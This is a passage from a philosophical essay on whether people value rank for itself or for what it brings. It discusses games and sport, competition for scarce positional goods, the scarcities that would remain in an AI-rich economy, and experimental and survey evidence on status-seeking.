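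A person can drop those claims and still care more about chess than about singing. Ann may have begun to love chess because she won, but that origin doesn't make her love of it a mistake. To find out whether she values chess more because doing so flatters her, she could ask what she would do if she fell to last place. If she would still care about chess, her commitment doesn't depend on winning. If she would soon decide that singing mattered more, her real desire is to be ahead of somebody at something. Once she saw this, she might find little satisfaction in a victory she had arranged by choosing the contest after she knew the result, or she might not mind as long as she won.

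Reflection could also bring back the conflict over rank that people's differences had reduced, by leading them to agree about which achievements matter. Suppose that Ann, Ben and Cara reflected together and came to share one view of how much chess, singing and running are worth. However good that view was, their satisfaction would again total 3, and if it favoured chess, Ben would be back at the bottom with 0.3. A procedure such as CEV would do better here if people's values converged on letting one another pursue different things, but not on which of those things was best.

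## Competitive games and sport as rivalry people endorse

Ann and Ben can be glad to compete even if they care about the same things. When they play chess, each tries to beat the other and at most one can win, yet both may have looked forward to the match all week. They know the winner gets nothing useful and that losing is unpleasant. Games are the clearest case of people trying to finish above someone else while fully understanding what they are doing.

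### Suits's definition of a game

In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Sport* (2020) lists four elements of his longer definition: a goal, means, rules and an attitude. A golfer's goal is to get a ball into a hole, which anyone could do without playing golf. Suits called this the prelusory, or pre-game, goal. The rules forbid the most efficient means, such as carrying the ball to the hole, and require the golfer to use clubs. The golfer accepts these rules because they make golf possible.

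Hurka and Tasioulas, in *Games and the Good*, contrast a golfer with a farmer who harvests by hand because he can't afford a machine. The farmer's method is inefficient, like the golfer's, but he would give it up if he could, so he isn't playing a game.

On this definition, it is hard to argue that players are confused about what they are pursuing. Smith's poor man's son wrongly believed that a palace would make his life easy. A golfer doesn't believe that a ball is more useful in a hole, so Brandt's procedure of vividly picturing the facts would have no false belief to correct.

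### Playing for the sake of the struggle

Nguyen's *Games* (2020) distinguishes two reasons for trying to win. An achievement player wants the win itself, or something that follows from it, such as prize money. A striving player adopts the goal of winning for the sake of the struggle, which reverses the usual pattern of choosing a means because one wants the end.

Nguyen's evidence that striving players exist includes his own racquetball matches with his wife. He tries as hard as he can to win each one, but he would refuse free lessons, because he would soon be much better than her and neither of them would enjoy playing. In Twister, a player who doesn't try to keep their balance spoils the game. But the best moment comes when everyone falls over, so a player who cares only about winning misses the point.

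Players must really want to win while the game lasts. Nguyen tells of a ten-year-old who was beating his father at Monopoly and kept slipping him money to keep the game going. The boy was enjoying himself but had missed something about how games work. Nguyen calls the player's temporary goal a disposable end. Camp quotes Nguyen's explanation that a person can drop such an end without much damage to their lasting values or identity.

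Disposable ends complicate the distinction between instrumental and final desires. During the match, Ann seems to want victory for its own sake. But she let herself want it because doing so makes for a good game, and her lasting desire is for the game.

### One chess match at three levels

Suppose that Ann and Ben are equally good and both are striving players. They want different things at different levels.

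| | Ann wants | Ben wants | Can both have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the board | Ben's king trapped | Ann's king trapped | No |
| In the game | To win by legal moves | To win by legal moves | No |
| In playing at all | A close, absorbing match | A close, absorbing match | Yes |

The bottom row lies outside the game. The Marginalian (2026) quotes Suits's remark that the goal of participating is not, strictly speaking, part of the game. Ann and Ben therefore want different results, but both want to play the match. Each even needs the other to try to win, since Ann would be bored if Ben let her win.

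Most players probably still care a little about the result after the game ends. Suppose a good match is worth *g* to each player, and the winner later gains a further *w* from the result, while the loser loses *w*. If there are no draws, a player whose chance of winning is *p* can expect *g* + (2*p* − 1)*w*.

If *g* is 3, *w* is 4 and the players are evenly matched, each can expect 3 on average, so both agree to play. But the loser ends up with 3 − 4 = −1 and wishes they hadn't played. If *w* is only 1, the loser still has 2 and is glad to have played. Players will therefore agree to some contests that they wouldn't endorse after losing, because a loser endorses the contest only if *g* is greater than *w*. A striving player, whose *w* is 0, gets 3 whether they win or lose.

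Nguyen concludes in *Competition as Cooperation* that a game is zero-sum for players who care lastingly about the win. In this example, only the part that depends on the result is zero-sum. The two players' total is 6 however much they mind losing, because both also enjoy the match. Hurka's example of the baseball player Pete Rose shows how wanting to win and enjoying the game can coexist. Rose was notorious for how much he would do to win. Late in a 1975 World Series game, he told an opposing coach that, win or lose, they were in the greatest game ever played. His team lost, and he said much the same afterwards.

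### Difficulty and excellence

Hurka thinks games are worth playing because they are difficult, and because people who play for love of the game choose them for that difficulty. He measures an achievement by how many smaller achievements go into it. Each goal a person reaches counts for 1, plus 1 for every other goal they reached as a means to it. Suppose winning a chess match requires two intermediate goals, such as controlling the centre and weakening the king's defences, and each of these requires two smaller ones. The winner then scores 7 for the win, 3 for each intermediate goal and 1 for each of the four smaller ones, for a total of 17.

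A loser who reached every goal except the win would score 10. On this account, a contest can create value for both players, but more for the winner. Ann would then have a reason to want victory that remains after the game ends. Tasioulas disagrees with Hurka and holds that the main good in games is play rather than achievement, and winner and loser can share that good more easily. Nguyen similarly argues that achievement can't explain all the reasons people play, which include the beauty of an elegant move.

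The philosopher Robert Simon offered a more cooperative account of sport. Hamilton College summarizes his model as a "mutually acceptable quest for excellence". In this model, opponents help each other develop and display their abilities, and a victory matters as a sign that someone has played well. This fits a distinction in *When Wanting the Best Is Bad* between wanting to be the best, which excludes everyone else, and wanting to do one's best.

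Simon's account describes training better than it describes a match. Nguyen points out that a basketball player with an easy shot takes it, even though a harder one would show more skill. If the players were only helping each other to excel, they would take turns setting each other suitable challenges. Another philosopher of sport, Scott Kretchmar, objects that athletes want the victory for themselves, and that talk of cooperation sounds like something losers tell themselves afterwards. He adds that a player can make up for an earlier defeat only if winning matters.

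Nguyen replies that the game can be longer than one match. A footballer might care about a result for several seasons, because that makes the story of defeat and recovery more exciting, and still stop caring after leaving the league. Nguyen accepts that some athletes want victory to be something they keep for good, but denies that they understand sport better than other athletes.

### Rivals worth keeping

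A competitor who values the contest can want to win today but can't consistently want a victory so complete that nobody is left to play. In *Homer's Contest*, Nietzsche attributes a version of this idea to the ancient Greeks. He starts from the poet Hesiod, who described one goddess of strife who drives people to war and another who makes a poor man work harder when he sees a rich neighbour, and sets potter against potter. Nietzsche stresses that the Greeks counted envy among the good goddess's gifts, so the rivalry he admires is less friendly than Simon's.

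Nietzsche gives the same explanation for ostracism, the practice of banishing a leading citizen. When the people of Ephesus expelled Hermodor, they declared that nobody among them should be the best, and that anyone who was could be the best somewhere else. He thought the original purpose was to revive competition that one man's superiority had ended, so that several outstanding people would spur one another on and keep one another within limits.

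Nietzsche's warning example is Miltiades, the Athenian general who won the battle of Marathon and then had no equal. Miltiades used the city's money and his own reputation to pursue an old private grudge, failed, and died in disgrace. Nietzsche blames the lack of rivals, though great power and fame might explain the story just as well. Even if he is right, the example shows only that a final victory can be bad for the victor, and people can want one anyway. Ostracism is also a poor model for rivalry that everyone endorses, since it restored the contest for the others by exiling Hermodor. Sports leagues and golf handicaps keep contests close with much less harm to the strongest player.

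### Consent, skill, exit and stakes

The loser's consent isn't enough to make a contest good for both players. Nguyen imagines a skilled martial artist who looks for cocky beginners, gets them to agree to a fight and then humiliates them. He also imagines a husband who is angry with his wife and proposes Diplomacy, a board game of lies and betrayal, suspecting that she will hate it. She agrees and has a miserable evening. Both victims consented, but neither got a struggle they valued. The players also need comparable skill and a game that suits them. With *g* at 3 and *w* at 4, a player with a 10% chance of winning can expect −0.2. One-sided matches are also usually dull, which lowers *g*.

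The other conditions concern what depends on the result and whether people can leave. In *Pitting People Against Each Other*, Hussain (2020) sees nothing wrong with a casual game of tennis, but objects to contests that control access to important goods within a group that people can't easily leave. In his example, a married couple plays Scrabble for fun, and then to decide who washes the dishes. Eventually, the partner with the worse record will have to give up a career if they have children, and refusing to play counts as a loss. The rules of Scrabble haven't changed, but each partner now has a strong reason to ignore the harm that winning does to the other.

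Hussain makes the same argument about work. Two junior physicists each have a 50% chance of a permanent post, and one's success doesn't affect the other's. The department then decides that only one of them will get a post. Each still has a 50% chance, and the contest is fair. But where each could once be wholeheartedly pleased when the other published a paper, now every paper one publishes brings the other closer to failure. Hussain thinks the department wrongs them by giving them powerful reasons to disregard each other, even if they are such good friends that they never become hostile.

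How much competition damages solidarity may depend on the number of rivals. Kendall, in *The more the merrier*, finds that some solidarity remains when four people compete instead of two, possibly because a competitor who is going to lose anyway can still hope that a particular rival wins.

Hussain would have people meet a fixed standard instead of beating one another where possible, and elsewhere would keep competition but limit how much winners gain and losers lose. His argument shows why the case for games doesn't extend to every contest for rank. Ann can endorse losing to Ben at chess because she loses so little and can stop whenever she likes, but someone competing for medical care has much to lose and can't just stop. Nguyen likewise warns against filling work and education with leaderboards, since people can't put aside the goals of ordinary life as they can a game's goals when the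 match ends.

### Whether the winner wants rank or the activity

Some cheating seems to show that a competitor wants to finish first and cares little about the game. For Suits, someone who is ready to break the rules whenever nobody will notice isn't really playing, so cheating can't give that person the activity of playing. Doping, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of the cyclist Lance Armstrong, is weak evidence that an athlete wants rank for its own sake. Winning also brings money and fame, and an athlete who would prefer a clean race may take drugs because rivals do. Cheating under a false name in an online game with no prize would be better evidence.

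The kind of rank the cheat wants also matters. Human Kinetics, a publisher of books on sport, summarizes an argument by the philosopher Nicholas Dixon that a contest fails when cheating decides it, because the result no longer shows who is better. A cheat who wanted to be the best cyclist can't take pride in the medal, just as Helen couldn't take pride in a post she got by mistake. But a cheat who wanted only to be above the others in the record books has succeeded, at least until someone finds out, and accurate reflection might not reduce that satisfaction.

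Nguyen's thought experiments can separate the motives of honest players. He imagines a secret training programme that would guarantee a top player a lifetime of easy wins. Players who value skill or rank would accept it, but those who value the struggle might refuse. A drug that erased a player's last month of progress every month would appeal only to those who enjoy the struggle of learning. To distinguish players who value skill from those who value rank, one could offer to make every rival worse, which would raise a player's rank without improving their skill.

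Even a player who wants rank can sometimes fit into a game that everyone else enjoys. Nguyen has more than once saved an evening with an aggressive guest by bringing out a board game. The guest tried to crush everybody, and the others enjoyed resisting. If the guest wins, the others lose nothing they care about after the game, so the conflict becomes serious only when two such people play each other. Such games give someone with Fukuyama's megalothymia a harmless outlet, provided that beating people who don't mind losing is satisfying enough.

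### Contests in a world without need

Suits took his title from Aesop's fable of the grasshopper who played all summer while the ant worked. He defended the grasshopper by imagining a utopia where people can have any useful thing without effort. He argued that playing games would be everyone's main occupation there, and so must be the highest good. One of his utopians could order a house by telepathy but builds it by carpentry because that takes skill.

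Hurka accepts that such games would be valuable but denies that they are the highest good. If people could cure every disease by pushing a button, someone in utopia could still go through all the steps of practising medicine, but would not save anyone who needed it. Hurka thinks a difficult activity is better when it also produces something good, so Nelson Mandela deserves more admiration than the chess champion Garry Kasparov. This objection applies more to medicine played as a game than to chess, because curing people was never part of the value of chess.

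Nick Bostrom considers a similar world in *Deep Utopia* (2024), where technology can do every practical task better than people can. He suggests that people could still give themselves artificial purposes, goals they adopt to have something to strive for. If Ann's goal is to beat Ben by her own efforts, no machine can reach it for her. Chess provides some evidence that people would still care about such goals. Computers have been able to beat the best human players for decades, and people still play one another and care who wins.

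If everyone's needs were met, some contests would be friendlier, because nobody would have to win to pay for a home. But if people then admired little except success in games, Ben would find it harder to take losing lightly or to stop playing.

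## Caring about rank because scarce goods go to the highest placed

A person who envies nobody and takes no pleasure in winning can still have a good reason to care about rank. If Ann, Ben and Cara apply for a hospital's only surgical post, Cara needs to be better qualified than the other two, however good she already is. She may like them both and wish all three could have the post. Her desire for rank is instrumental, and she would no longer have that desire if the hospital had three posts.

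A good is allocated by rank when more people want it than can have it and it goes to those who stand highest in some ordering. Employers rank applicants by qualifications, selective schools rank children by exam results, and house sellers rank buyers by how much they will pay. People looking for a partner may prefer the richest suitor. In politics, a donation buys more influence when other donors give less. Cara could try to get ahead in all of these ways without valuing being ahead for its own sake.

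### Hirsch on what growth cannot supply

Hirsch thought that allocation by rank would become more important as societies grew richer. Once growth had given most people enough food, clothing and shelter, they would want things that only a few had enjoyed before, such as suburban homes, land for leisure and senior jobs. The supply of these would not keep up with demand. Tyssedal finds three possible results in Hirsch's account.

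If anyone can use the good, it becomes crowded. For example, families move to a suburb to be near open country, but then other families build further out and the first suburb is no longer near open country.

If access to a scarce good has a price, the result resembles an auction. Suppose ten households with incomes of 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100 want two plots by the sea, and each will bid the same share of its income. The plots go to the households earning 90 and 100. Doubling every income doubles the bids but doesn't change who gets the plots. But if only the household earning 80 had its income raised, to 95, it would get one. It therefore has a reason to care about its relative income even if all it wants is a plot by the sea.

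Hirsch argued that as more people compete for senior jobs, employers can ask for more education, so applicants study for years to get jobs that once required less. The Harvard Crimson's *Progress on Tiptoe* (1977), a review of Hirsch's book, compares this to a circus crowd in which one man stands on tiptoe to see better and soon everyone does the same.

Hirsch is clearly right that the supply of some goods can't grow in step with income, although builders can usually fit a few more houses into a good neighbourhood. His forecast that richer people will put more effort into competing is weaker, because it doesn't follow from limited supply. *Are there social limits to growth?*, a discussion paper from Statistics Norway, examines the related claim that status matters more as consumption grows. Extra consumption may well become less valuable compared with extra status, but prices also change,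 and the effect of those changes can be larger. The paper concludes that there is no general reason to expect more status-seeking in richer societies.

### A race for places in a queue

Competition for fixed places can waste effort. For example, Ann, Ben and Cara stand first, second and third in a queue for goods that are running out. First place is worth 6, second place 3 and third place 0. Anyone can move up one place by spending 2 in effort, unless the person in front spends 2 to stay ahead.

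| | Ann | Ben | Cara | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody spends | 6 | 3 | 0 | 9 |
| Only Cara spends | 6 | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| Everyone spends | 4 | 1 | −2 | 3 |

If only Cara spends 2, she moves up and gains 3 in return. Ben then has a reason to defend his place, and Ann has the same reason to defend hers against Ben. If all three spend 2, the order is unchanged and each loses 2. Cara would then do better to stop spending, since she comes last either way. But if the others also stopped, she could move up again by spending 2, so the contest may never settle.

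This can happen even if none of them enjoys being in front. Each wants what is at the counter, and if there were enough for everyone, nobody would spend anything to get ahead in line.

### Brighouse and Swift on relative holdings

Brighouse and Swift (2006) drew a moral conclusion from goods whose absolute value to a person depends on how much they have compared with others. Their main examples are education, legal representation and political influence. A person can become worse off without losing any of these goods, as a job applicant does when a rival gets a doctorate. Brighouse and Swift also call health a "latent" positional good, because people value it mainly for itself but a healthier applicant has an advantage.

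They concluded that people who want to help the worst off but don't care about equality as such have a reason to support "levelling down", which means taking some of a positional good from those who have most. In their view, this benefits everyone who has less, at least in one respect.

Tyssedal thinks this is false of education. Suppose ten people compete for three good jobs, which go to the three with the most education. Narrowing the gaps in education without changing the order doesn't change who gets the jobs. If all ten have the same education, employers must choose in some other way, and seven people still miss out.

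Tyssedal is right that levelling down creates no jobs, but this argument leaves out a benefit to the worst off. In the queue example, a rule against spending would raise Cara from −2 to 0, although she would still be last. Limits on education could help the worst off in the same way if the extra years of study did little except improve people's places in the queue. Much education does more than that, so the limits could also do harm.

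Other remedies are less drastic. Cass reports the philosopher Christopher Freiman's argument that growth can create more good jobs, and that unequal education may contribute to this growth. Growth can therefore help people who want interesting work, but not those who want the most senior post. Brighouse and Swift suggest weakening the link between education and rewards, for instance by equalizing wages or making jobs more equally interesting. In the queue example, nobody would have a reason to spend 2 if all three places were worth 3.

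### How a marriage norm can make relative wealth matter

Economists have shown that a whole society could behave as if it valued relative wealth even if nobody in it did. *Social Norms, Savings Behavior, and Growth* (Cole, Mailath and Postlewaite, 1992) treats status as a ranking that determines how well people do at getting things that markets don't allocate. A working-paper version (Cole, Mailath and Postlewaite, 1991) gives the examples of a good seat in church, a respectful audience and the cemetery plot with the best view, then focuses on marriage.

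In the model, every couple has a son and a daughter. Women differ in an ability that they can't sell but that makes their households better off. Couples care about their own consumption, the wife's ability, and how well their son and his male descendants will do, but not about rank itself. They decide how much to consume and how much to leave to their son.

Suppose that a woman with several proposals accepts the richest man. The richest man then marries the woman with the most ability, and so on down to the poorest. A larger inheritance now helps a son in two ways, because it pays for consumption and improves his marriage. Parents save up to the point where

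*u*′(*c*₀) = *β*[*A* *u*′(*c*₁) + *m*′(*k*)].

The left side is the value to the parents of the consumption they give up for the last unit of saving. On the right, *β* is the weight they give to their son's welfare, *A* is what a unit of saving produces, and *u*′(*c*₁) is the value to the son's household of a little more consumption. The last term, *m*′(*k*), is the improvement in his marriage from a slightly larger inheritance. If wealth didn't affect marriage, this term would be zero and the parents would save less.

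Almost every family therefore saves more than it otherwise would, but no family overtakes another. As in the queue, the family at the bottom has no reason to save more, because its son will make the same match anyway. Competition is stronger when families are nearly equal in wealth, because a small extra inheritance would then move a son ahead of many rivals. The extra saving leaves later generations with larger inheritances, but it doesn't get sons the better marriages their parents wanted.

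The same people behave differently under a norm that gives a son his father's rank as long as the father married a woman of the matching rank. If a man marries outside his rank, his descendants fall to the bottom. Saving more no longer gets a son a better match, so families save only what they would if all marriages were arranged in advance. Cole and colleagues call this the aristocratic equilibrium. It can exist only if families care a great deal about their descendants and wealth is unequal enough at the bottom that a low-ranked man can't save enough to tempt a higher-ranked woman to break the rule.

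In the model, a concern with relative wealth comes entirely from the way a society allocates other things. This shows that the concern can arise that way, but not that people's actual concern does. Cole and colleagues mention very rich people who keep working hard and taking risks to become richer, and they suggest that everyone would like to be the richest person in the world. A final desire for rank would explain this at least as well. Only cases in which rank brings no benefit can distinguish the two explanations, and some experiments have created such cases.

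*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) describes a similar race. In its model, AI replaces all human labour, and each household receives a share of the AI labour proportional to (*k*/*K*)^*λ*, where *k* is the household's wealth when this happens and *K* is the average. Everyone gets the same share if *λ* is 0, while a household that is 10% richer gets 10% more if *λ* is 1.

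The households in Maresca's model care only about consumption, yet when *λ* is 1, the expectation of such AI raises one-year interest rates to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% when wealth doesn't affect the shares. Everyone tries to save more, but nobody gains on anyone else. Changing *λ* works like changing the marriage norm, because it alters behaviour without altering what people want. The result depends on assuming that wealth will decide who controls AI labour and that the total amount of labour is fixed. If households could build more AI workers, they would have less reason to compete for a share.

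### What reflection does to an instrumental concern

Suppose Cara wants a degree from a famous university because good jobs go to people with better degrees than their rivals. Under Railton's test, we consider what a fully informed Cara would want the ordinary Cara to want in her actual circumstances. The degree would still help her get a good job, so the informed Cara would want her to want it. The informed Cara might want her to want it more if the ordinary Cara had believed that employers looked only at whether applicants could do the work. Brandt's procedure would also leave her concern in place, since vividly picturing the competition for jobs doesn't reduce it.

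The result changes if idealized reflection places Cara in a world with good jobs for everyone. Being ahead would then bring her nothing, so she would stop caring about it, even though her reasoning would be no better than before.

Whether a theory should hold Cara's circumstances fixed depends on its purpose. Advice about her own good should, because she has to live in them. A procedure such as CEV could change her circumstances, so it shouldn't treat her wish to outrank Ben as something she values in itself. If it did, it might preserve a ranking she would gladly do without.

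Cara's preferences can be conditional. She wants to be ahead if good jobs go to the highest placed, and otherwise doesn't care. She has this preference whether or not jobs are allocated that way, so a theorist can record it without deciding which of the two worlds to imagine. The theorist must then find out which worlds are possible, because assuming that good jobs are plentiful won't help Cara if they will remain scarce.

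People who compete for places may also agree about the rules of competition. Ann, Ben and Cara each want to move up or stay ahead in the queue, but all three prefer a ban on spending, which leaves them with 6, 3 and 0 respectively, to a race, which leaves them with 4, 1 and −2. They would not all agree to draw lots, because each could then expect 3 on average, which is less than Ann has now. Reflection could therefore bring agreement about stopping the wasteful spending and still leave a dispute over who gets the scarce goods.

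Shortages caused by other people's behaviour are harder to classify. The marriage norm exists only because people follow it, and they might choose a different one if they all reflected together. Imagining a new norm is more reasonable than imagining a longer coastline. But Cara can't change the norm by herself, and a family that stopped saving while everyone else continued would fall behind.

### What would stay scarce in a very rich economy

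Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) considers an economy in which machines can do everything that people can. Natural beaches, historical artifacts and clear flight paths for private jets would still be scarce. People could also keep competing over contest goods, such as legal services, marketing, weapons and political persuasion, even if these became plentiful, because what matters is how much each side has relative to the other. If Ann sues Ben and both can afford ten times as much legal work as before, neither may be any closer to winning. Some of these contests have natural limits. Beyond a certain point, more legal work may add nothing, and the strength of the evidence will decide the case. In a war, though, the larger force may keep its advantage however large both forces become.

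Song (2026) shows in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* that when automation makes other goods cheap, goods in fixed supply, such as beaches and city centres, become more expensive only if people spend less in total on automated goods. Suppose a society has resources worth 100 and uses 60 of them to produce automated goods. If people care equally about the fixed good and the remaining resources, the fixed good earns a total rent of 100 − 60 = 40. If automation cuts spending on automated goods to 20, the rent rises to 80. If lower prices instead lead people to buy so much more that they spend 70, the rent falls to 30.

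In Song's model, once people's spending on automated goods is settled, each person's share of the fixed good is a weighted average of their share of the remaining purchasing power and their share of ownership of the fixed good. The rent doesn't determine who gets it. With equal weights, if Cara has 10% of the purchasing power and owns no land, she gets the use of 5% of the land. As long as those shares stay the same, she gets 5% however cheap everything else becomes. Relative wealth therefore determines how much land each person can use, even though nobody in this model cares about rank.

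Substitutes could make desirable locations somewhat less scarce. Forethought points out that people have repeatedly found substitutes when a good became expensive enough, for instance by developing farming methods that need less land. An excellent artificial coast might satisfy someone who wants a sea view, but it would not satisfy someone who wants the beach where they grew up.

Human attention is harder to replace. Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, expects that as people grow richer, they will spend more on things like teaching, therapy and hospitality, where another person's presence is part of the value. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that verifiably human involvement will become a luxury and a status symbol. The supply of human attention per person can't grow much, however rich people become. If each person can give someone else their undivided attention for ten hours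 a day, people can receive only ten hours on average. Machines could listen to everyone who just wants a listener, but a pianist who wants a human audience would still have to compete for one. Attention doesn't always go to the highest placed, since friends can take turns listening to each other.

Influence over collective choices is limited for a different reason. If a million people decide something together, Ann can have more than a millionth of the influence only if others have less, whatever technology is available. A society can nevertheless give everyone one vote and restrict what money can buy in politics. Without such restrictions, people who wanted a say would have a strong reason to care about relative wealth, even if they had every comfort. Forethought adds that wealth may become concentrated among people who compete for status by investing rather than spending. If influence followed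 wealth, it would then go largely to the people who most want to be richest.

### Equal citizenship

Influence is also part of what makes people equal citizens, and this gives Cara a different reason to care about her relative position. In the queue, she wants a good she could enjoy just as much if nobody else existed, whereas she can be an equal citizen only if there are other citizens.

Cass argues that neither growth nor weakening the link with rank can provide equal citizenship. If one class of citizens has ten legal rights and another has five, doubling both numbers leaves the second class as inferior as before. And because equal standing is itself a relative position, there is no link with rank to weaken.

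Cass's account of civic status has three parts. People need a suitable distribution of things such as basic liberties, education and healthcare. They must receive these because they are equals, not out of pity. Everyone must also know this, and know that the others know it. Citizens with identical rights would still lack this public standing if each was unaware of what rights the others had.

Cara would still have this concern if, while reflecting, she imagined that nothing was scarce. She could have excellent housing and medical care and still object to belonging to an inferior class. On reflection, she might also find a reason to care about differences in wealth she had previously ignored. Cass imagines a very rich society in which people need cashmere shirts and crocodile leather shoes to count as somebody. Cara wouldn't be cold without them, but others might not take her seriously. She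 would have a stronger complaint if education or wealth gave a small elite most of the political and economic power.

All citizens can be equals at once, so her wish does not create the conflict that the queue does. Cass argues that equality is also the best arrangement for whoever would otherwise be lowest. The poorest may gain from an income inequality that makes everyone richer, but nobody can gain in civic status by ranking below other citizens.

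A rival view is that people need only sufficient status, not equal status. According to Cass, Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen suggests that this view might permit some hierarchies, such as a religious follower's worship of a respectful guru or a boss's limited authority over an employee who could work elsewhere. Justin Tosi similarly claims that people don't need equal status in every part of life, so workplaces can have managers. Cass replies that these inequalities seem harmless because the people involved remain equal citizens. This reply is convincing when the follower can leave and the employee can find another job. But if Cara could not leave the hospital, and its head could punish her for how she voted, her low rank at work would also make her less than an equal citizen.

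## Is rank wanted for itself? The experimental and survey evidence

Cara would stop caring about her rank if the hospital had a surgical post for every applicant. How many people are like her is an empirical question. If people want rank only for what it brings, as in the matching model where richer sons marry better, they should stop giving things up for it when it brings nothing. If they want it to protect a fragile sense of their own worth, which is how Rawls explained most hostile envy, they should lose interest once they feel secure. Goetz and McLendon would expect some people to still want to be ahead in both cases.

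Many people probably have mixed motives. If the hospital cut the head's salary, Helen might want the post less but still want to outrank her colleagues. The important question is therefore how much of the desire remains after researchers remove one of the reasons for it.

### Choosing between imagined incomes

In a survey published in 1998, Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked 257 staff and students at Harvard's School of Public Health whether they would rather earn $50,000 while others earned $25,000, or $100,000 while others earned $200,000. About half chose the lower income with the higher rank. Respondents cared most about their relative standing in attractiveness and praise from a supervisor, and least about their standing in holidays. *Do You Prefer Having More or More than Others?* (Grolleau and Saïd, 2008) reports a French survey that asked similar questions about a wider range of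 things, including visible and less visible goods, and advantages for one's children as well as oneself. The results mostly agreed with the American ones.

These surveys record what people say they would choose, but not why. Someone can lose a partner to a better-looking rival, or a promotion to a colleague who gets more praise, whereas a colleague's long holiday doesn't make anyone else's less restful. People who cared only about the benefits of rank could therefore give much the same answers as people who wanted rank for itself. A later survey by Solnick is just as ambiguous. According to the University of Vermont, where she taught, it suggested that Americans want to be "just ahead of the Joneses". They might want this because they value being ahead for itself, or because a narrow lead is enough to outbid the Joneses for a house. The choices are also hypothetical, so nobody gives up any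 money by choosing the smaller income.

### Giving up money for applause

*Status as a Valued Resource* (Huberman, Loch and Önçüler, 2004) tested whether people would give up money for public recognition. In an early version of the experiment, Huberman and colleagues divided 80 students at the University of Pennsylvania into groups of four and gave each student 30 cards. Each chose how many cards to hand in. The experimenter mixed the cards the group had handed in and drew one, and its owner won the first stage. Only this winner could win $20, with a probability equal to the share of the 30 cards they had kept. A winner who had handed in 20 cards, for example, would have a one in three chance.

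Handing in more cards makes it easier to win the first stage but harder to win the money. Suppose the other three players hand in 13 cards each. A player who hands in *x* cards then wins the $20 with probability

*x*/(*x* + 39) × (30 − *x*)/30,

which is highest when *x* is also 13. Players who cared only about their average winnings, and expected the same of the others, would therefore hand in 13 each.

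In 11 of the groups, the first-stage winner got only a chance at the money. In the other nine, the students knew from the start that the experimenter would announce the winner and encourage the rest to offer congratulations. Students handed in 16.1 cards on average without this recognition and 17.7 with it. If everyone handed in the average number, recognition lowered each player's expected winnings from about $2.32 to $2.05. The students went their separate ways afterwards, so a reputation for winning couldn't help them later.

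This is evidence that some people value recognition even when it brings them nothing else, but the sacrifice was only about 27 cents and the result was barely statistically significant. The whole increase came from men, who handed in 16.7 cards without applause and 19.7 with it, while women handed in 15.3 either way. One of the four women who won said she was a bit embarrassed. Even without applause, students handed in three more cards than money alone would justify. Huberman and colleagues suggest that winning itself carries some status, though students may also have misjudged the odds.

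The experiment also can't show whether the men wanted to be above the others or just wanted applause. To find out, the experimenter could have had each group applaud all four of its members. Players who wanted only applause would then have had no reason to hand in extra cards.

The published version covered five national cultures. People in all five gave up some money for status, but how much they valued status varied with their culture's "power distance", a measure of how far its members accept unequal power. If that pattern is reliable, upbringing affects how strongly people want status, and the result of an extrapolation could depend on the society in which people imagine growing up.

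### Paying to beat strangers

Charness, Masclet and Villeval (2013), in *The Dark Side of Competition for Status*, came closer to isolating rank. They paid 585 French students a flat wage of one euro per two-minute period to decode numbers into letters, a task chosen because it was dull. Students could instead read the two magazines in their cubicles without losing pay. They worked in groups of three that changed after each of the ten periods.

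Students who saw only their own score solved 23.2 problems per period on average. Those who also saw how they ranked in their group solved 28.8, and far fewer of them did no work at all. The difference might show a desire for rank, but students also learned from the scores how much work other people thought reasonable.

Two other versions of the experiment are more revealing, because students could pay to change the ranking after finishing the work. In one, they could buy themselves extra points, and in the other, they could pay to take points away from someone else anonymously. Each point cost five cents, and a better rank brought no money. In the simplest versions, about 35% of students bought points at least once, and about 35% sabotaged someone at least once. When the computer also gave the best performer a gold medal and the worst a donkey's hat, these figures rose to 41% and 51%.

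Students mostly bought sabotage against the person ranked immediately above them or someone with the same score, as they would if they were trying to gain a place. Malice alone wouldn't explain why they spared those below them. However, some of the sabotage was blind revenge, since students did more of it after losing points themselves. Students were also less likely to sabotage people from their own school, but more likely to buy points to get ahead of them.

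The students had already seen their real scores and could learn nothing more about their ability by buying a point, so curiosity about how good they were can't explain why they paid. They also couldn't take pride in having earned the higher place. In the version where students could raise their own scores, their partners could even see that they had done so. Some people therefore seem to want a higher place that they don't deserve, which Smith's love of praiseworthiness would not lead them to seek.

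But at the start of each period, these students' new partners still saw how often they had come first and last, though not how they had done it. The partners knew only each student's gender and school, so any admiration was anonymous and brief, but people may care about even that. The desire for rank was also usually weak. Without medals and hats, only 7% of students sabotaged anyone in a typical period, and those who did spent about 20 cents. Around half or more of the students in each version never paid anything.

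### Income rank and life satisfaction

Laboratory games last an hour or two and involve small sums. Surveys of well-being cover much more of people's lives, but they make it harder to separate rank from its benefits.

Boyce, Brown and Moore (2010), in *Money and happiness*, asked whether people's satisfaction depends on their income, on how it compares with the average for people like them, or on its rank. Suppose Ann earns 60 and the others in her comparison group earn 20, 30, 40 and 100. She is above the average of 50 and ranks second. If the top income doubles to 200, the average rises to 70 and Ann falls below it, but she still ranks second. In British survey data, rank predicted life satisfaction, while neither income itself nor the comparison group's average income had an effect. *Additional analyses*, a follow-up note covering 86,679 observations, reports the same conclusion under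 other statistical assumptions.

Boyce and colleagues infer that a pay rise makes someone happier only if it raises their rank, which necessarily comes at others' expense. They also found that people give more weight to those above them than to those below. If so, gains and losses in satisfaction from rank may not cancel out when an AI adds them up.

The finding fits a final desire for rank, but Hirsch's auction would produce a similar pattern, because what a household can get depends on how many others can outbid it. A high income rank may also bring respect at work and in the neighbourhood, and the local-ladder studies suggest this respect matters more than income. And because the data are observational, another factor, such as good health, may help people both earn more than their peers and enjoy life.

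Norway provides better evidence about cause and effect. In 2001 its tax records became easy to search online, so anyone could look up a neighbour's income. This did not in itself change anyone's income. *The Effects of Income Transparency on Well-Being* (Perez-Truglia, 2020) uses surveys from 1985 to 2013 to estimate that the gap in happiness between richer and poorer people then grew by 29%, and the gap in life satisfaction by 21%.

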